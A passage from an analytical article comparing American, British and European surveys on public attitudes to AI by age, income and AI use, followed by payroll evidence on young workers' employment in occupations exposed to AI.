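| June 2026 | 55 / 11 | 51 / 12 | 47 / 8 | 59 / 4 |

The 2021 question was slightly different, because Pew introduced it with a short description of AI programs and what they do. Concern barely changed between that survey and the next, so the new wording probably made little difference.

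Concern then jumped by 13 to 16 points in every age group between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks before the December survey, so many people probably first tried or heard about a chatbot between the two surveys. After 2023, concern fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and hardly changed among those aged 30 to 49 or over 65. Among under-30s, it dipped to 39 percent in 2024, then rose by eight points in each of the next two years.

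Pew's sample probably included several hundred people under 30. With 400 each year, the margin of error on a change between two years would be about ±7 points, or slightly more after weighting. An eight-point rise in one year could therefore be partly noise, but the 16-point rise since 2024 is too large to be noise alone.

Even so, under-30s had only caught up with older people. In June 2026 they were more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, but level with the other two age groups within the margin of error. Under-30s had a net score of −44, and over-65s were still the most negative at −55. In 2024 the scores were −20 and −55, so the gap shrank from 35 points to 11. This is a weaker result than Public First's, which found that the young were the most negative.

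The pattern is similar for jobs. In August 2024, 61 percent of under-30s thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and by June 2026, 73 percent did. Over the same period, the share rose from 66 to 74 percent among people aged 30 to 49, from 69 to 72 percent among those aged 50 to 64, and from 58 to 63 percent among over-65s. Young adults used to be less pessimistic than the middle-aged but are now about as pessimistic. The over-65s, few of whom still depend on a wage, are less pessimistic than the other groups.

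### Pew's question on AI's impact

On another question, Pew did find young adults the most negative. In February 2026 it asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, both for society and for respondents personally. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), 48 percent of under-30s expected a negative impact on society and 14 percent a positive one, a net score of −34. The net score was −22 among people aged 30 to 49 and −20 in both older groups.

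On AI's impact on themselves, under-30s had a net score of −17, compared with −4 among both 30-to-49s and 50-to-64s, and −11 among over-65s. Optimism reportedly rose steadily with age in the August poll, but it did not on either of these questions. The three older groups were almost level on AI's impact on society.

Older people were also much more likely to say they were not sure. On the question about society, 21 percent of over-65s gave that answer, compared with 8 percent of under-30s. Excluding people who were not sure, 52 percent of under-30s and 44 percent of over-65s expected a negative impact on society, so older people's uncertainty explains only part of the gap. It explains most of the gap on personal impact, where the same calculation gives 42 percent of under-30s and 39 percent of over-65s.

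This may also be why the two Pew questions rank the age groups differently. In June, Pew did not offer "not sure" as an answer to the question on concern. An older person with no idea how AI will turn out can still feel more concerned than excited about it, but in February the same person could decline to make a prediction. Public First's result would be in line with Pew's February survey if it asked for a prediction, but more surprising if it asked about feelings.

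### Other surveys that found young people souring

Gallup has asked a similar question every year since 2023 for Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47 percent of adults aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. The rise since 2025 was the largest in any age group. Among all adults, 40 percent gave that answer in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Young adults therefore went from ten points below the average in 2023 to eight points above it in 2026. Gallup's article gives no sample size, so the margin of error for young adults is unknown, but chance is unlikely to explain a 20-point rise in two years in any sample of reasonable size.

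The share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30 to 20 percent in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

Gallup also runs a separate survey of Generation Z, which it defines as people born between 1997 and 2012. *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* covers 3,465 people aged 13 to 28 who answered online in March 2025. *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 a year later. Gallup recruited the adults at random and reached most of the teenagers through parents on its panel. The margins of error were ±2.4 and ±3.6 points, so a change of more than about four points is unlikely to be chance.

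The share of young people who said AI made them excited fell from 36 to 22 percent between the two surveys, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27 to 18 percent. Anger rose from 22 to 31 percent, while anxiety was almost unchanged, at 41 percent in the first survey and 42 percent in the second. About half used AI at least weekly in both years. Even among daily users, the share who felt excited fell by 18 points.

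In Gallup's surveys, the share of Generation Z workers who thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits rose from 37 to 48 percent. But the share of Generation Z who expected AI to harm their ability to think carefully about information was 49 percent in 2025 and 42 percent in 2026, which Gallup does not count as a significant change. If young Britons resemble young Americans in this, a growing fear for independent thinking probably did not turn them against AI, although many already had that fear.

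#### Quinnipiac's telephone polls

Quinnipiac University in Connecticut polls Americans by having live interviewers call randomly generated telephone numbers, which makes it hard for anyone to take part repeatedly under a false age. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports interviews with 1,562 adults in April 2025, and its release of the same title (2026) reports 1,397 interviews in March 2026. Both times, interviewers asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives.

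| Generation | April 2025: good / harm | March 2026: good / harm | Change in net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z adults (born from 1997) | 47% / 42% | 36% / 55% | −24 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 44% / 40% | 40% / 52% | −16 |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 40% / 42% | 33% / 57% | −22 |
| Baby Boomers (1946–1964) | 30% / 51% | 33% / 58% | −4 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 23% / 43% | 22% / 48% | −6 |

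Generation Z began with the highest net score and fell the most, but Generation X fell almost as far. Boomers were already negative and changed little. Here too, most of the gap between young and old had closed by March 2026, when Generation Z had a net score of −19, slightly better than every older generation except Millennials.

These subgroups are small. Quinnipiac's stated margin of error of ±3.3 points for its 2026 poll implies a design effect of about 1.6. If each poll included 200 members of Generation Z and had that design effect, the 13-point rise in the share expecting harm, from 42 to 55 percent, would only just exceed its margin of error of about ±12 points.

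The change on jobs was larger. The share of Generation Z who thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 61 to 81 percent, well outside the margin of error. They had been level with Millennials in 2025, but in 2026 they were ten points above them and 15 above Boomers. Of the repeated American questions, this one most clearly supports the August finding that 18- to 24-year-olds worried about career prospects.

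But young people with jobs were not especially worried about losing them to AI. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 26 percent of employed Generation Z respondents were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 34 percent of employed Millennials. Quinnipiac asked this only of people with jobs, so the result leaves out unemployed graduates and most full-time students, who may have more reason to worry about finding a first job.

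In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll, Generation Z was no more worried than adults overall that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves. In both groups, 83 percent were very or somewhat concerned, but only 44 percent of Generation Z were very concerned, compared with 54 percent of all adults.

National opinion then seems to have stabilized. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September 2026 release, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 53 percent of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. The share expecting more good stayed at 34 percent. Those figures are for adults of all ages, so a recovery in optimism among older people could have hidden a further fall among the young.

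### American polls that found the young more hopeful

A May 2026 poll for The Economist came closest to measuring optimism the way the August poll apparently did, but its result was the opposite. YouGov asked Americans whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society. Under-30s were the most optimistic age group, at 33 percent, and people aged 45 to 64 the least, at 19 percent. Pessimists clearly outnumbered optimists in every age group.

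In the same poll, 45 percent of under-30s thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. Younger adults were also less likely to think AI was moving too fast (64 percent, compared with 79 percent of over-65s). But 60 percent of under-30s were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depended on, compared with 51 percent of all adults.

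These answers do not contradict each other, but fake respondents who agree with everything could produce the same pattern, making young people look both more hopeful and more anxious than they are. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, while Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac recruit their adult respondents at random. That is a reason to give the YouGov result less weight but not to dismiss it, particularly since YouGov's British panel found young adults more hostile to AI than any other survey did in June.

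CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) also reports a YouGov poll from May. Most Americans of all ages expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but younger people were somewhat less likely to expect this. CBS suggests this may be because they are more familiar with AI. Quinnipiac's researchers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their March poll, in which Generation Z reported the most knowledge of AI and the most pessimism about jobs.

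The 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey had a similar result to CBS's. In it, 75 percent of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, compared with 79 percent of all adults and 84 percent of people aged 45 to 59. The figure for young adults had risen 13 points in a year. In the Gallup and CBS surveys, then, young people were slightly less likely than older people to expect job losses. In Pew's they were about as likely as the middle-aged to expect them, and in Quinnipiac's they were much more likely than older people to. Every survey that tracked change over time found young people's views moving in the same direction.

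### When the turn came

Several American polls from 2025 found that younger people were keener on AI than older people, which helps to show when young people turned against it. Echelon Insights, a polling firm, asked voters the same questions in July 2023 and August 2025. *How Do American Voters Feel About AI?*, by James and Elbaum, reports that the share of voters under 50 who thought AI would be helpful to humanity rose from 42 to 55 percent, while the share who thought it would be harmful fell from 33 to 29 percent. The share who expected it to make their own lives better rose from 35 to 52 percent. Older voters also became less worried, but ended up about evenly split. James and Elbaum also cite a June 2025 YouGov survey in which younger adults expected AI to have a more positive effect on society than older adults did.

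Public First's own 2025 American survey is less direct evidence, because the age differences it highlights are not about optimism. Dupont and colleagues report that more people expected AI to make things better than worse, and that under-35s were interested in a wider range of uses for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a person). Under-35s were also more likely to think an AI could do their job.

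These findings seem to conflict with Pew's, since concern among under-30s was already rising by June 2025. Part of the explanation is that the two pollsters used different age bands. Echelon's younger group runs up to 49, and Pew found almost no change between 2024 and 2025 among people aged 30 to 49, who could have kept the under-50s favourable overall while people in their twenties became more negative. Echelon also compared only two dates, so opinion among younger voters could have peaked in 2024 and already been falling by August 2025.

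The change probably came in two stages. Young Americans began to worry more between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, when Pew and Gallup both recorded a rise of eight or nine points. They were still at least as favourable as older people on most questions, although in the Bentley survey the share who saw more harm than good was already five points above average. Their more favourable view had largely gone by February and March 2026, when Pew found them the most negative age group about AI's impact and Quinnipiac found that their net score had fallen by 24 points.

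Public First's August poll came after this, so an unusually negative group of 18 to 24-year-olds would fit the timing of the American shift. It would fit less well with the ONS survey from June, in which young Britons were still the most likely to expect a personal benefit. British opinion may be following American opinion with a delay, or the two countries may differ.

### Age, generation or the moment

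Young people could be negative about AI for three kinds of reason, and each implies a different future for their views. An age effect comes from a stage of life. For example, people of any generation who are looking for a first job may dislike a technology that threatens entry-level work, then feel better about it once they are established. A generation effect, or cohort effect, belongs to people born in certain years and stays with them as they grow older. A period effect comes from events, such as the release of ChatGPT, and can change opinion at every age at once.

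These are hard to separate using surveys because a person's age is always the year of the survey minus the year of birth. Suppose events alone made pessimism rise by two points every calendar year. The figures would be the same if events had no effect, but pessimism rose by two points with each year of age and was two points higher for each later year of birth. If *a* is age, *p* the year of the survey and *c* the year of birth, then *p* = *a* + *c*, so 2*p* = 2*a* + 2*c*. However much data we collect, we can't tell the two explanations of a steady trend apart without an outside assumption.

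Sudden changes are easier to interpret. Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by at least 13 points in every age group Pew surveyed. Respondents were less than a year older, and each group contained almost the same birth years. Neither ageing nor new generations could change opinion that fast, so the rise must be a period effect.

The later rise in concern among under-30s also came mostly from people changing their minds. The 18 to 29 age band covers 12 birth years, and between August 2024 and June 2026 about two of them aged out and were replaced by two younger ones. If those who stayed had remained 39 percent concerned and every newcomer had been concerned, the total would have reached only 49 percent, but Pew found 55 percent. Gallup's Generation Z surveys confirm this, because they covered the same birth years both times and found that excitement fell by 14 points.

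Earlier surveys show that young people have not always been the most negative about AI. Under-30s were the least concerned group in every Pew survey from 2021 to 2025, though by 2025 they were only a point below people in their thirties and forties. Something after 2024 affected young adults more than others. Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that worsening prospects for entry-level workers may be behind the growing anger. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27 percent of 18- to 34-year-olds thought that they or someone they knew had already lost a job to AI.

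The series can't show whether those events hit young adults hard because of their stage of life or their generation. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 83 percent of Generation Z adults thought AI tools designed for speed would make learning harder in future, compared with 74 percent of those still at school, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. This may be a small clue that views of AI become more negative as people leave school and look for work. But the adults were also born earlier, so the gap could instead reflect a difference between older and younger members of the generation.

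Pew's surveys in the 2030s should show whether young adults' worry about AI comes from their generation or their stage of life. If today's young adults are still unusually worried at 35, and the next group of 20-year-olds is not, generation would be the better explanation. If they worry less as they settle into careers, while new 20-year-olds are as worried as today's, stage of life would be the more likely cause.

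## Whether wealth or use of AI explains the age gap

In the August poll, optimism about AI rose with both age and wealth. Older people tend to be wealthier, so wealth may explain part of the age gap. Wealth alone could plausibly produce a gap of up to about ten points, but probably not a much larger one. Use of AI explains the gap even less well, because young people use AI most and people who use it tend to be more positive about it.

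### How a wealth gap can look like an age gap

Suppose that 50 percent of wealthy people and 30 percent of everyone else are optimistic about AI, whatever their age, and that 20 percent of the young and 60 percent of the old are wealthy. Out of 100 young people, 10 of the 20 wealthy ones and 24 of the other 80 are optimistic, for a total of 34 percent. Out of 100 old people, 30 of the 60 wealthy ones and 12 of the other 40 are optimistic, for a total of 42 percent. The share of optimists is eight points higher among the old, even though a young person and an old person with the same wealth are equally likely to be optimistic.

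The gap equals the difference in the share who are wealthy (40 points) multiplied by the difference in optimism between the wealthy and everyone else (20 points), which gives 8 points. With the same shares, the wealthy would have to be 50 points more optimistic than everyone else to produce a 20-point age gap.

A cross-table with separate results for wealthy and less wealthy people in each age group would show whether this had happened in August. In the example, both wealthy groups would be at 50 percent and both less wealthy groups at 30 percent. If older people were still ahead at each level of wealth, something besides wealth would have to explain the gap.

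A regression makes the same comparison for several traits at once. It estimates how much optimism differs between people who differ in one trait but are alike in the others. In the example, a regression on age alone estimates optimism as 34 + 8 × *old*, where *old* is 1 for an old person and 0 for a young one. Adding wealth changes this to 30 + 20 × *wealthy* + 0 × *old*, so the estimated effect of age falls from 8 to 0.

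Public First does not appear to have published a regression or a breakdown by wealth within age groups. Walkden's notice links to the polling tables but mentions neither. The breakdown would be imprecise because it would split the young respondents into very small groups. A regression can partly avoid this problem if we assume that wealth makes the same difference at every age, but that may be wrong.

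Even if wealth explained the whole gap, young people would still be less optimistic than old people. They would be less optimistic because they have less money, and their views might improve as they built up savings.

### Income and class in other surveys

American polls have found large differences by income. In April 2025, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 60 percent of people with household incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, while 59 percent of those with household incomes below $50,000 expected more harm than good. The gap was smaller but still wide in Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey.

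| Household income | April 2025: good / harm | March 2026: good / harm | Change in net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 26% / 59% | 26% / 60% | −1 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 36% / 46% | 38% / 55% | −7 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 49% / 37% | 37% / 55% | −30 |
| Over $200,000 | 60% / 30% | 52% / 41% | −19 |

The poorest households were already negative about AI in 2025 and hardly changed. Households in the $100,000 to $200,000 range went from positive on balance to about as negative as the group below them. If the 2026 sample included 150 people from the richest households and 400 from the poorest, the 26-point gap between them in the share expecting more good would have a margin of error of about ±12 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

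These figures give a rough limit on how much of the age gap in the August poll wealth could explain. If wealthy Britons were 26 points more optimistic than everyone else, as the richest American households were compared with the poorest, the shares in the invented example would produce an age gap of about ten points. That estimate is generous, because the 26-point difference leaves out the households between the richest and the poorest.

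But optimism doesn't always rise with age, even when it rises strongly with income. In the April 2025 poll, richer Americans were more positive than poorer ones, and younger generations were more positive than older ones. By March 2026, the generations were about equally positive, apart from the very oldest, while the income gap remained. One possible reason is that income is a poor measure of wealth among retired people.

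Europeans showed a similar combination in 2024. Verian's *Artificial Intelligence: European opinion divided* (2025) reports on two Eurobarometer surveys that Verian carried out for the European Commission in April to May and September to October of that year. Across the EU, 55 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on people's way of life over the next 20 years, and 35 percent expected a negative one. The most optimistic were people who considered themselves upper class (72 percent), students (69 percent) and people aged 15 to 24 (67 percent). Pessimism was most common among unemployed people and those who had left education by age 15 (43 percent in both groups), followed by people aged 55 and over (41 percent).

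The Eurobarometer supports the August result on class but contradicts it on age, since it found young people more optimistic than their elders. Its fieldwork took place before most of the decline in young Americans' views of AI, and it did not cover the UK. Young people generally have less wealth than their elders, so if wealth made Europeans more optimistic, comparing people of equal wealth would probably have made the young look even more optimistic.

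The closest thing to the missing British regression is an analysis by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, cited in *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025). Gilbert and Zandermann wrote the paper for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. In the analysis, people on low incomes saw significantly less net benefit in AI even with all other variables held constant, so income seems to matter in Britain separately from age.

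Gilbert and Zandermann also ran their own regression on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 UK adults from May and June 2025. With age, income and other traits held constant, graduates were 5 percent more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society, and people in white-collar jobs were more positive too. But young people were again the least worried. Among those aged 16 to 24, 16 percent saw AI mainly as a risk, compared with 41 percent of those aged 65 to 74. Gilbert and Zandermann call age the strongest predictor of attitudes, although the 16 and 41 percent figures are not adjusted for income or other traits.

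### Why richer people might be more optimistic

One proposed reason is that wealthy people own shares, directly or through a pension, and expect to gain if AI raises company profits. None of these surveys asked about shareholding, so there is no direct test. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, the widest income gap in the good-or-harm questions was on health care, where 66 percent of the richest group and 34 percent of the poorest expected AI to do more good. Shareholding doesn't explain that gap especially well, because share prices have little to do with health care. Richer people may instead expect better treatment from the health system, or trust the technology more. In the same poll, 32 percent of the richest group and 18 percent of the poorest thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time.

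Another proposed reason is that richer people have more secure jobs. Quinnipiac found some support for this, since 21 percent of workers in the richest households were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, compared with 30 to 32 percent in each of the other income groups. But white-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to have this concern (32 percent to 22) and also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in their lives (43 percent to 32). Feeling safe from AI at work therefore can't be the main reason for white-collar optimism.

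They may instead feel able to adapt. In the Tony Blair Institute survey, 66 percent of workers who were confident in their AI skills expected AI to help with parts of their job over the next year while leaving its core intact, compared with 45 percent of those who lacked confidence. Gilbert and Zandermann also found that confidence had grown since March 2024 mainly among people on higher incomes.

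People may also expect the gains from AI to go to those who own it. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 68 percent of UK adults thought AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", while 10 percent thought it would mainly benefit working people and the middle class. The remaining 22 percent were not sure. The question seems to have had no option for everyone benefiting about equally, which probably raised the 68 percent somewhat.

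Fewer people mention wealth without prompting. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* describes a survey that asked people to explain in their own words how AI would change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered mentioned AI replacing workers, automating jobs or concentrating wealth among its owners. Change Research counted these answers together and called job loss and economic displacement the dominant theme, so fewer than one in five mentioned wealth.

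Distrust of AI's owners is common, but it may not differ enough between rich and poor to explain the income gap. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45 percent of the poorest group and 48 percent of the richest thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests. Only 5 percent and 8 percent, respectively, thought they did.

The answers differed more by age. Fifty-two percent of Generation Z and 43 percent of Boomers thought that AI's leaders did not represent them, but half of Boomers said they didn't know enough to answer. Among people who chose a side, nearly nine in ten in both generations felt unrepresented. Young people may therefore be no more suspicious of the industry than older people with an opinion, though Gallup found that young people's trust in businesses' use of AI was falling.

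Students don't fit a simple explanation based on money. Most have low incomes and few savings, but they were among the most optimistic groups in the Eurobarometer and in King's College London's April survey. Male students were especially positive: 52 percent called AI good for humanity, compared with 30 percent of all men, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*. Their parents' wealth or the careers they expect may matter more than the money they have now.

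The best-documented difference between rich and poor is how much they use AI. In March 2026, 62 percent of American workers in households above $200,000 used it at work, compared with 11 percent in households below $50,000.

### Why the heaviest users can be the least optimistic

If using AI made people optimistic about it, young people should be the most optimistic, because they are the most likely to have used it. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a Focaldata survey of 2,093 UK adults in late March. It found that 88 percent of 18 to 24s and 92 percent of 25 to 34s had used an AI chatbot. The share then fell with each age group, to 46 percent of people aged 65 and over.

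People who use AI tend to see it more favourably. In the Tony Blair Institute survey, 26 percent of people who used generative AI at work every week saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56 percent of people who had not used it in the past year. Both figures cover only people in work, so the difference doesn't simply reflect retired people's lack of interest. In Gilbert and Zandermann's regression, weekly users were 20 percent more likely than less frequent users to see AI as an opportunity for society, after adjusting for age, income and other traits.

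This is compatible with the August result. The next table combines the King's figures for chatbot use with invented figures for optimism.

| Age group | Share who use AI | Optimistic users | Optimistic non-users | Optimistic overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 88% | 32% | 12% | 30% |
| 65 and over | 46% | 55% | 35% | 44% |

AI users are 20 points more optimistic than non-users in both age groups. But young users are less optimistic than old non-users, so young people are less optimistic overall even though more of them use AI. Statisticians call the general problem Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

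In this example, the share who are optimistic is 14 points lower among the young than the old overall, but 23 points lower among both users and non-users. The overall gap is smaller because more young people use AI. If only 46 percent of them did, as among the old, 21 percent would be optimistic. So if using AI makes people more positive, the overall gap in the August poll understates how much less optimistic young people are than older people who use AI as much.

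In the King's survey, 18 to 24s were heavy users of chatbots but were also the age group most opposed to the NHS using AI in clinical decisions, with 49 percent against, compared with 36 percent of people aged 65 and over. They may have known more about AI's mistakes, or felt differently about a tool they choose to use than about one somebody else uses on them.

#### Which causes which

Gilbert and Zandermann call the link between use and optimism "potentially circular". People may come to like AI because they find it useful, or they may use it because they already liked it. A third factor, such as a desk job in which AI saves time, could also lead to both. Their regression adjusts for occupation and other measured traits, but it can't show whether use or optimism came first.

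If people mostly use AI because they like it, that would help to explain why young users might be less enthusiastic than old ones. In an age group where fewer than half have tried chatbots, those who have are likely to be the most enthusiastic, while a group where nearly nine in ten have tried them must include many users who don't much like AI. Average enthusiasm would then differ between young and old users even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

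How people use AI may also matter. In the March 2026 American poll, 21 percent of Generation Z workers used AI to help with their jobs, compared with 37 percent of Millennials and 39 percent of Generation X. Young people may use AI a lot for study or entertainment without getting the benefits at work that make richer and older employees view it favourably.

In Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll, Generation Z was more optimistic than Boomers, with 47 percent expecting AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 30 percent of Boomers. Among people who used AI tools very often, 74 percent expected more good than harm, compared with 50 percent of those who used them sometimes, 28 percent of those who rarely did and 20 percent of those who never did. If everyone had held the average view for their level of use, 43 percent of Generation Z and 32 percent of Boomers would have expected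 more good than harm. Use could therefore account for roughly 11 points of the 17-point gap.

The same calculation for income predicts 50 percent in the richest group and 34 percent in the poorest. The actual figures were 60 and 26 percent. AI use could account for about half of the income gap, but richer people were more positive than their use alone would suggest.

Neither calculation shows that using AI made people more optimistic, and later results make a simple causal effect less likely. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. Optimism fell most among people who considered themselves well informed. Among those who felt they knew a great deal about AI, the share expecting more good than harm fell from 58 percent in 2025 to 40 percent in 2026,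 while among those who felt they knew hardly anything, it rose from 20 to 22 percent. By 2026, half of the people who felt they knew most were very concerned about AI, compared with 31 percent of those who felt they knew least.

To tell whether using AI makes people more optimistic about it or optimistic people are more likely to use it, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after they began using AI, or give a randomly chosen group access and compare their views with those of the rest.

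### The UK AI Compass on age and income

Diffusion, the research organisation behind the UK AI Compass, argues on a web page about the project, *The UK wants AI built for us, not over us*, that age, income and location reveal little about what someone thinks of AI. If so, there would be little age gap to explain. The project surveyed 2,911 UK adults through YouGov in December 2025, including extra respondents from ethnic minorities and marginal constituencies.

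In its own figures, 63 percent of 18 to 24s were more concerned than excited about future advances in AI, compared with 78 percent of people aged 55 and over. The net scores were −38 and −67. The 15-point difference in concern is unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error is probably about ±9 points. Concern was lowest among 35 to 44s, at 58 percent, so it did not rise steadily with age. But the older half of the population was clearly more worried than the younger half, the reverse of the August pattern.

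Groups differ much more when age, gender and education are combined. On Diffusion's page, men under 50 with degrees have a net score of −7 and women over 50 without degrees have a net score of −79, a gap of 72 points.

The claim about income is harder to check. The demographic chapter of Stone's report covers gender, age, education, geography and ethnicity, but not income. In that chapter, Stone also seems to disagree with the web page, ranking "economic position" above age as a predictor. Much of the evidence in the report concerns economic beliefs, such as whether AI will mainly benefit the wealthy. Rich people can believe that too, so the belief doesn't measure a person's own economic position.

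Stone sorts people into six "mindsets" instead of demographic groups, based on their concern, excitement and other attitudes to AI. The mindsets were therefore bound to predict those attitudes well, and they do so far better than age does, with net scores ranging from +31 among "Market Optimists" to −98 among "Alarmed Populists". Voting intention is a fairer test because Stone didn't use it to build the mindsets. They predict it better than chance, since 40 percent of "Pragmatic Sceptics" intended to vote Green and 40 percent of "Disengaged Traditionalists" intended to vote for Reform UK.

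Social grade also seems to have no simple relationship with worry about AI across the mindsets. Pragmatic Sceptics have the largest share of people in the top three grades (A, B and C1), at 72 percent, and Disengaged Traditionalists have the smallest, at 48 percent, but the two groups are about equally likely to be concerned (81 and 83 percent). Two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists are 55 or over, so older people may not rank higher than younger people on this measure. If Public First used social grade to measure wealth in August, wealth is a less likely explanation for the age gap.

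Stone also argues that familiarity with AI doesn't reduce worry, because the share of people who are concerned ranges from 27 to 81 percent across the three mindsets whose members use it most. This range shows that users disagree with each other, which is expected because concern helped to define the groups. Across the whole sample, 31 percent of people who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11 percent of those who had not.

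Diffusion's claim is more convincing about individuals than about age groups. Suppose half of a sample were aged 18 to 24 and half were 55 and over, and 63 percent of the younger half and 78 percent of the older half were concerned. Age would account for less than 3 percent of the variation in who was concerned (the square of a correlation of about 0.16). Since most people in both groups were concerned, the best guess about any one person would be "concerned" at either age. The August poll, however, compared the averages of age groups, which can differ clearly even when age is a poor guide to any one person's view.

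## Employment data: is AI reducing young people's career prospects?

American payroll records partly support young people's worries about their careers. Since late 2022, employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the kinds of work AI does best, although economists still disagree about how much of the decline AI caused. Youth unemployment is high in Britain too, but the clearest job losses are in hospitality and retail, where AI is an unlikely cause.

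### Jobs lost and jobs never offered

In the Generation Lab poll for Axios, 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. That total consists of 3 percent who believed they had lost a job themselves and 24 percent who believed they knew someone who had. Another 61 percent knew nobody who had. Generation Lab questioned 1,075 people between 29 July and 4 August 2026, so the 3 percent is about 32 people.

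A figure like 24 percent can arise even if few people have lost jobs to AI, because each respondent knows many people. Suppose one person in 100 had lost a job to AI, and each respondent knew 30 people well enough to have heard about it. If those acquaintances were a random mix, 26 percent of respondents would know at least one person who had lost a job this way (1 − 0.99³⁰).

Respondents also have to guess why an employer let someone go. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, told Axios that it was easy to blame "one faceless thing". Research suggests that fewer people have lost their jobs because of AI than the poll implies.

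But the question covers only job losses, so it leaves out people who were never hired. In the same poll, 35 percent said it would be very difficult to find a job now, and another 43 percent said somewhat difficult. Those answers could reflect AI, a weak economy or both.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs

To separate AI's effects from those of the wider economy, researchers compare occupations by AI exposure, the degree to which AI could do or assist with their tasks. For a measure that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 rated each occupation's tasks. Researchers combine the ratings into a score for each occupation, then use the scores to divide occupations into five groups, or quintiles. Software developers are in the most exposed quintile, and cleaners and many manual workers are in the least exposed.

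A high score doesn't mean AI is replacing people. AI may make them faster, and a firm that can do the work more cheaply may win more customers and need more staff.

If AI reduces the demand for beginners, young people's employment should have grown more slowly in occupations exposed to AI than in others since ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A slump in demand for a whole occupation could have the same effect, but it should also affect older workers. If employment growth slows for accountants aged 23 but not for those aged 45, for instance, such a slump is not enough to explain the difference.

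### The American payroll study

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. It follows firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, enough to examine 22- to 25-year-olds in particular occupations. About 30 percent of the records had no job title, and where possible the researchers used the same person's title from another month.

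The study found no sign of mass job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed quintile. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline finding is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs, because 89 workers remain for every 100 in 2022, compared with 110 in the less exposed group.

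Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10 percent, much like employment in less exposed jobs.

Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the fall in exposed ones. The 19 percent is therefore not the share of young people who are out of work because of AI. Some young people may have taken less exposed jobs because they couldn't get an exposed one, which would widen the gap by making the exposed group smaller and the less exposed group larger.

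The study's successive estimates of 13, 16 and 19 percent also make the trend look steeper than it is. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites the original 13 percent, which *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised to 16 percent in November 2025. Both estimates allowed for events that affected a whole firm, but the 19 percent does not. By the new method, the gap was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in about a year. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the latest version, reports that estimates allowing for firm-wide events still point the same way but have become more sensitive to technical choices.

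#### Why there were few layoffs to notice

Most of the gap came from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at American firms for workers of every age. Among young workers, the rate at which people left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. If a wave of dismissals had caused the gap, that rate would have risen in the most exposed occupations, or fallen less than elsewhere.

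Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees. Every year 30 leave or are promoted, and the firm hires 30 more. If it hires only 20 one year, it ends that year with 90 juniors without dismissing anyone, so people who already work there may not notice a change. Junior employment has fallen by a tenth, but applicants have a third fewer openings.

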